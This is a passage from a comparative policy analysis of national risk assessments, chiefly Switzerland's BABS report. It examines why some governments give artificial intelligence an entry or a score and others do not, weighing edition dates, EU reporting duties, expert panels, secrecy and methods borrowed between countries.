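The publication date makes this test look stronger than it is. BABS chose its new hazards partly in response to a 2021 survey and a September 2022 information event, both before ChatGPT's release, and the catalogue from which it selects hazards dates from 2023. Even so, officials had chances to add AI and did not. They updated their files to take account of events as late as May 2025. They also considered technological change, removing the file on data centre failure because technology such as cloud services had made the scenario outdated.

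A new edition also keeps most of the old list. BABS carried over 41 of its 44 hazards from 2020. It revises its method by the motto "as much as necessary, as little as possible" so that readers can compare editions. Continuity helps readers track drought or armed conflict over time, but it gives established hazards an advantage over new ones. New Zealand rewrote its list more thoroughly, which may have made it easier to add AI.

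Belgium is an exception in the other direction, because its analysis lists AI even though its experts probably did much of their work before ChatGPT was released. The age of an edition therefore helps explain how much attention AI gets, but it does not determine whether officials give AI an entry.

### The European Union's reporting duty

Switzerland does not have to report its risks to the European Commission, and BABS still gives AI no entry, so the reporting duty is not needed to explain why a country leaves AI out. Canada's National Risk Profile and Australia's crisis framework support the same conclusion. The duty also does not prevent a government from listing AI, since Belgium has to report its risks and lists it.

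The duty might still have an effect in Ireland, because it applies only to the defence-led assessment. But the two documents also have different authors and purposes, so comparing them cannot isolate the duty's effect.

The reporting duty seems to influence the timing of assessments more than their content. Nearly all countries refer to the 2013 decision when they describe their national systems, according to the European Commission. Nine review their assessments every three years, as often as they must report, and another nine review them continuously. These shorter cycles give officials more chances to add AI than in Switzerland, which waits five years between full updates.

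Pursiainen and Rød point out that the Commission cannot force countries to make their assessments comparable. One official who had prepared a national assessment told them that the standard behind the first guidelines was designed for organisations and did not suit whole countries. If the Commission cannot get governments to use the same methods, it is unlikely to be why so many leave AI unscored.

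### Who takes part

About 265 experts contributed to the Swiss analysis. Of these, 68% came from the public sector, 26% from business and 6%, or about 16 people, from science. These figures alone don't show that the panel missed AI because it included so few scientists.

But the experts' main task was to develop and score scenarios for hazards that BABS and the responsible agencies had already selected. When BABS revises its catalogue of hazards, it considers trend studies from ETH Zurich, Swiss Re's yearly report on new risks and the World Economic Forum's global survey. Warnings about AI could have reached officials through any of these sources.

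Other countries also provide little support for this explanation. The Dutch network consists mostly of research bodies but has no separate AI scenario. Ireland's 2023 defence-led assessment has no known AI entry, although, according to the European Commission, it drew on expert groups and a Dublin City University survey of public opinion. Whether AI appears probably depends more on the few officials who approve the list than on the many experts who score it.

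### Secrecy and distance from AI companies

Secrecy better explains why some countries show no score for AI than why others have no entry for it at all. New Zealand names AI publicly but publishes nothing that shows how it ranks AI. Estonia's Government Office presents summaries of the agencies' analyses and refers readers to the agency concerned for more detail. Singapore is the only country where secrecy could explain everything that is missing from the table.

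Switzerland publishes its scores even for deliberate attacks, although its intelligence service and federal police helped design the scoring method. Other governments may have good reasons to be more cautious, but they do not have to keep scores secret just because the scores cover deliberate attacks.

A country's distance from the companies that build the most advanced AI explains little of the difference in how these eleven countries treat it. Those companies are mostly American or Chinese, so all eleven governments are assessing a technology that others largely control. New Zealand, one of the most remote, lists AI on its risk register, while the official risk profile of Canada, which borders the United States, has no known mention of it.

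A better test would include the countries where AI companies are based. The OECD found that the United States has no unified process for identifying and assessing new risks across its homeland security organisations, so hosting AI companies does not guarantee a systematic assessment. The British government has kept a separate register of AI risks since 2023, according to the OECD. It created a unit in its science and technology ministry to maintain it, which suggests that giving someone the task matters more than where AI companies are based.

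Distance from AI companies may still affect how much officials know. The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI reported it. Officials in a country with close links to AI companies might hear about such incidents sooner, although nothing in the table shows that this would lead the country to list AI in its risk assessment.

### Officials' own reasons

Governments have said little about why they include AI or leave it out. Belgium's reasons for not scoring emerging risks are the clearest, and the Dutch services explain why they see AI as an amplifier. Canada chose its first hazards by cost, so leaving AI out of its profile does not mean it judged AI harmless. New Zealand's entry does not explain why officials added AI when they did.

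BABS explains why it added or removed each file, and does not mention AI in those explanations. Its reasons for removing files suggest that officials would include an AI scenario only if they believed it was both feasible and serious compared with the hazards already on the list. BABS removed data centre failure because it was possible but less important for civil protection than other hazards. It removed an attack on a train carrying dangerous goods because this had become practically impossible now that chlorine trains travel more slowly and have stronger tank wagons.

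BABS does recognise some of AI's dangers. In its outlook chapter, it warns that combining AI with robotics and biotechnology carries considerable risks. It also says that automated control of critical infrastructure can increase resilience but also the risk of systemic failure or targeted cyberattacks. Elsewhere, it says that AI and autonomous weapons are fundamentally changing modern conflict.

A chart in the same chapter shows how strongly five trends are likely to affect nine hazards, including pandemics, cyberattacks and power shortages. The trends include digitalisation and autonomous robotics, but AI is not listed separately. This suggests that Swiss officials see AI as part of wider technological change, a view close to the Dutch one. They could change their minds before the next full update in 2030, because BABS continuously reviews whether to add hazards and can extend its risk matrix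 once it has analysed a new one.

### How countries borrow methods

Governments borrow risk assessment methods from one another. BABS modelled its procedure partly on those of the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. For deliberate acts, it took elements of an indicator-based method that the United Kingdom and Singapore had used and adapted them to Swiss conditions.

Poland and Sweden told the European Commission that they had revised their methods partly to align them with international standards and other countries' approaches. Officials also exchange experience at the OECD's High Level Risk Forum, which usually meets in Paris every December and holds webinars and workshops during the year. Switzerland helped develop the OECD's recommendations and drew on other members' examples in its own work.

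Countries can copy a scoring method more easily than a list of hazards. Switzerland could learn from how the Dutch score a disaster, but it has no use for their scenario of a flood from the sea. If a method makes it hard to score a danger that affects many sectors at once, every country that adopts it may struggle to score AI. But once one government had written a workable AI scenario, others could adapt it.

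The Dutch and Swiss assessments in the table both score their risks, and neither has a separate AI scenario. Because the Swiss borrowed from the Dutch, the two are not fully independent evidence of how scoring affects the way an assessment treats AI.

### What about a dozen cases can show

A single counterexample can disprove a simple explanation, such as the idea that a recent edition guarantees an AI entry. But there are eight possible explanations, several of which overlap, and only thirteen documents from eleven countries. That is not enough to measure how much each cause contributes, or to show what would have happened if BABS had been an intelligence service or had consulted more scientists.

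The countries are not a representative sample either. Pursiainen and Rød found public versions of only eight of the 31 national assessments that the Commission had reviewed, and they thought the published ones were probably better than average. Governments that publish their views on AI may also be the ones most interested in it. If a secret document showed that Singapore had scored AI, secrecy would look like a much more important explanation than it does now.

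The OECD compared Ireland, Israel, South Korea and the United States using documents and interviews with officials, and says its conclusions can be generalised only if researchers repeat the study in more countries. A comparison that relies mainly on published documents calls for even more caution.

Comparisons between documents from the same country are the most convincing, because its geography and political system stay much the same. They suggest that an edition's date affects whether officials mention AI, and that the document's purpose affects whether they give it an entry. But other things can change at the same time. New Zealand added AI while shortening its register, so it is impossible to tell whether officials would have added AI to the old list.

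Records of how officials chose which hazards to assess would be better evidence, especially if the records included the hazards they rejected. New editions will also help. If the Dutch network replaces its 2022 assessment and again includes no AI scenario, the edition's age will no longer be a good explanation for the omission.
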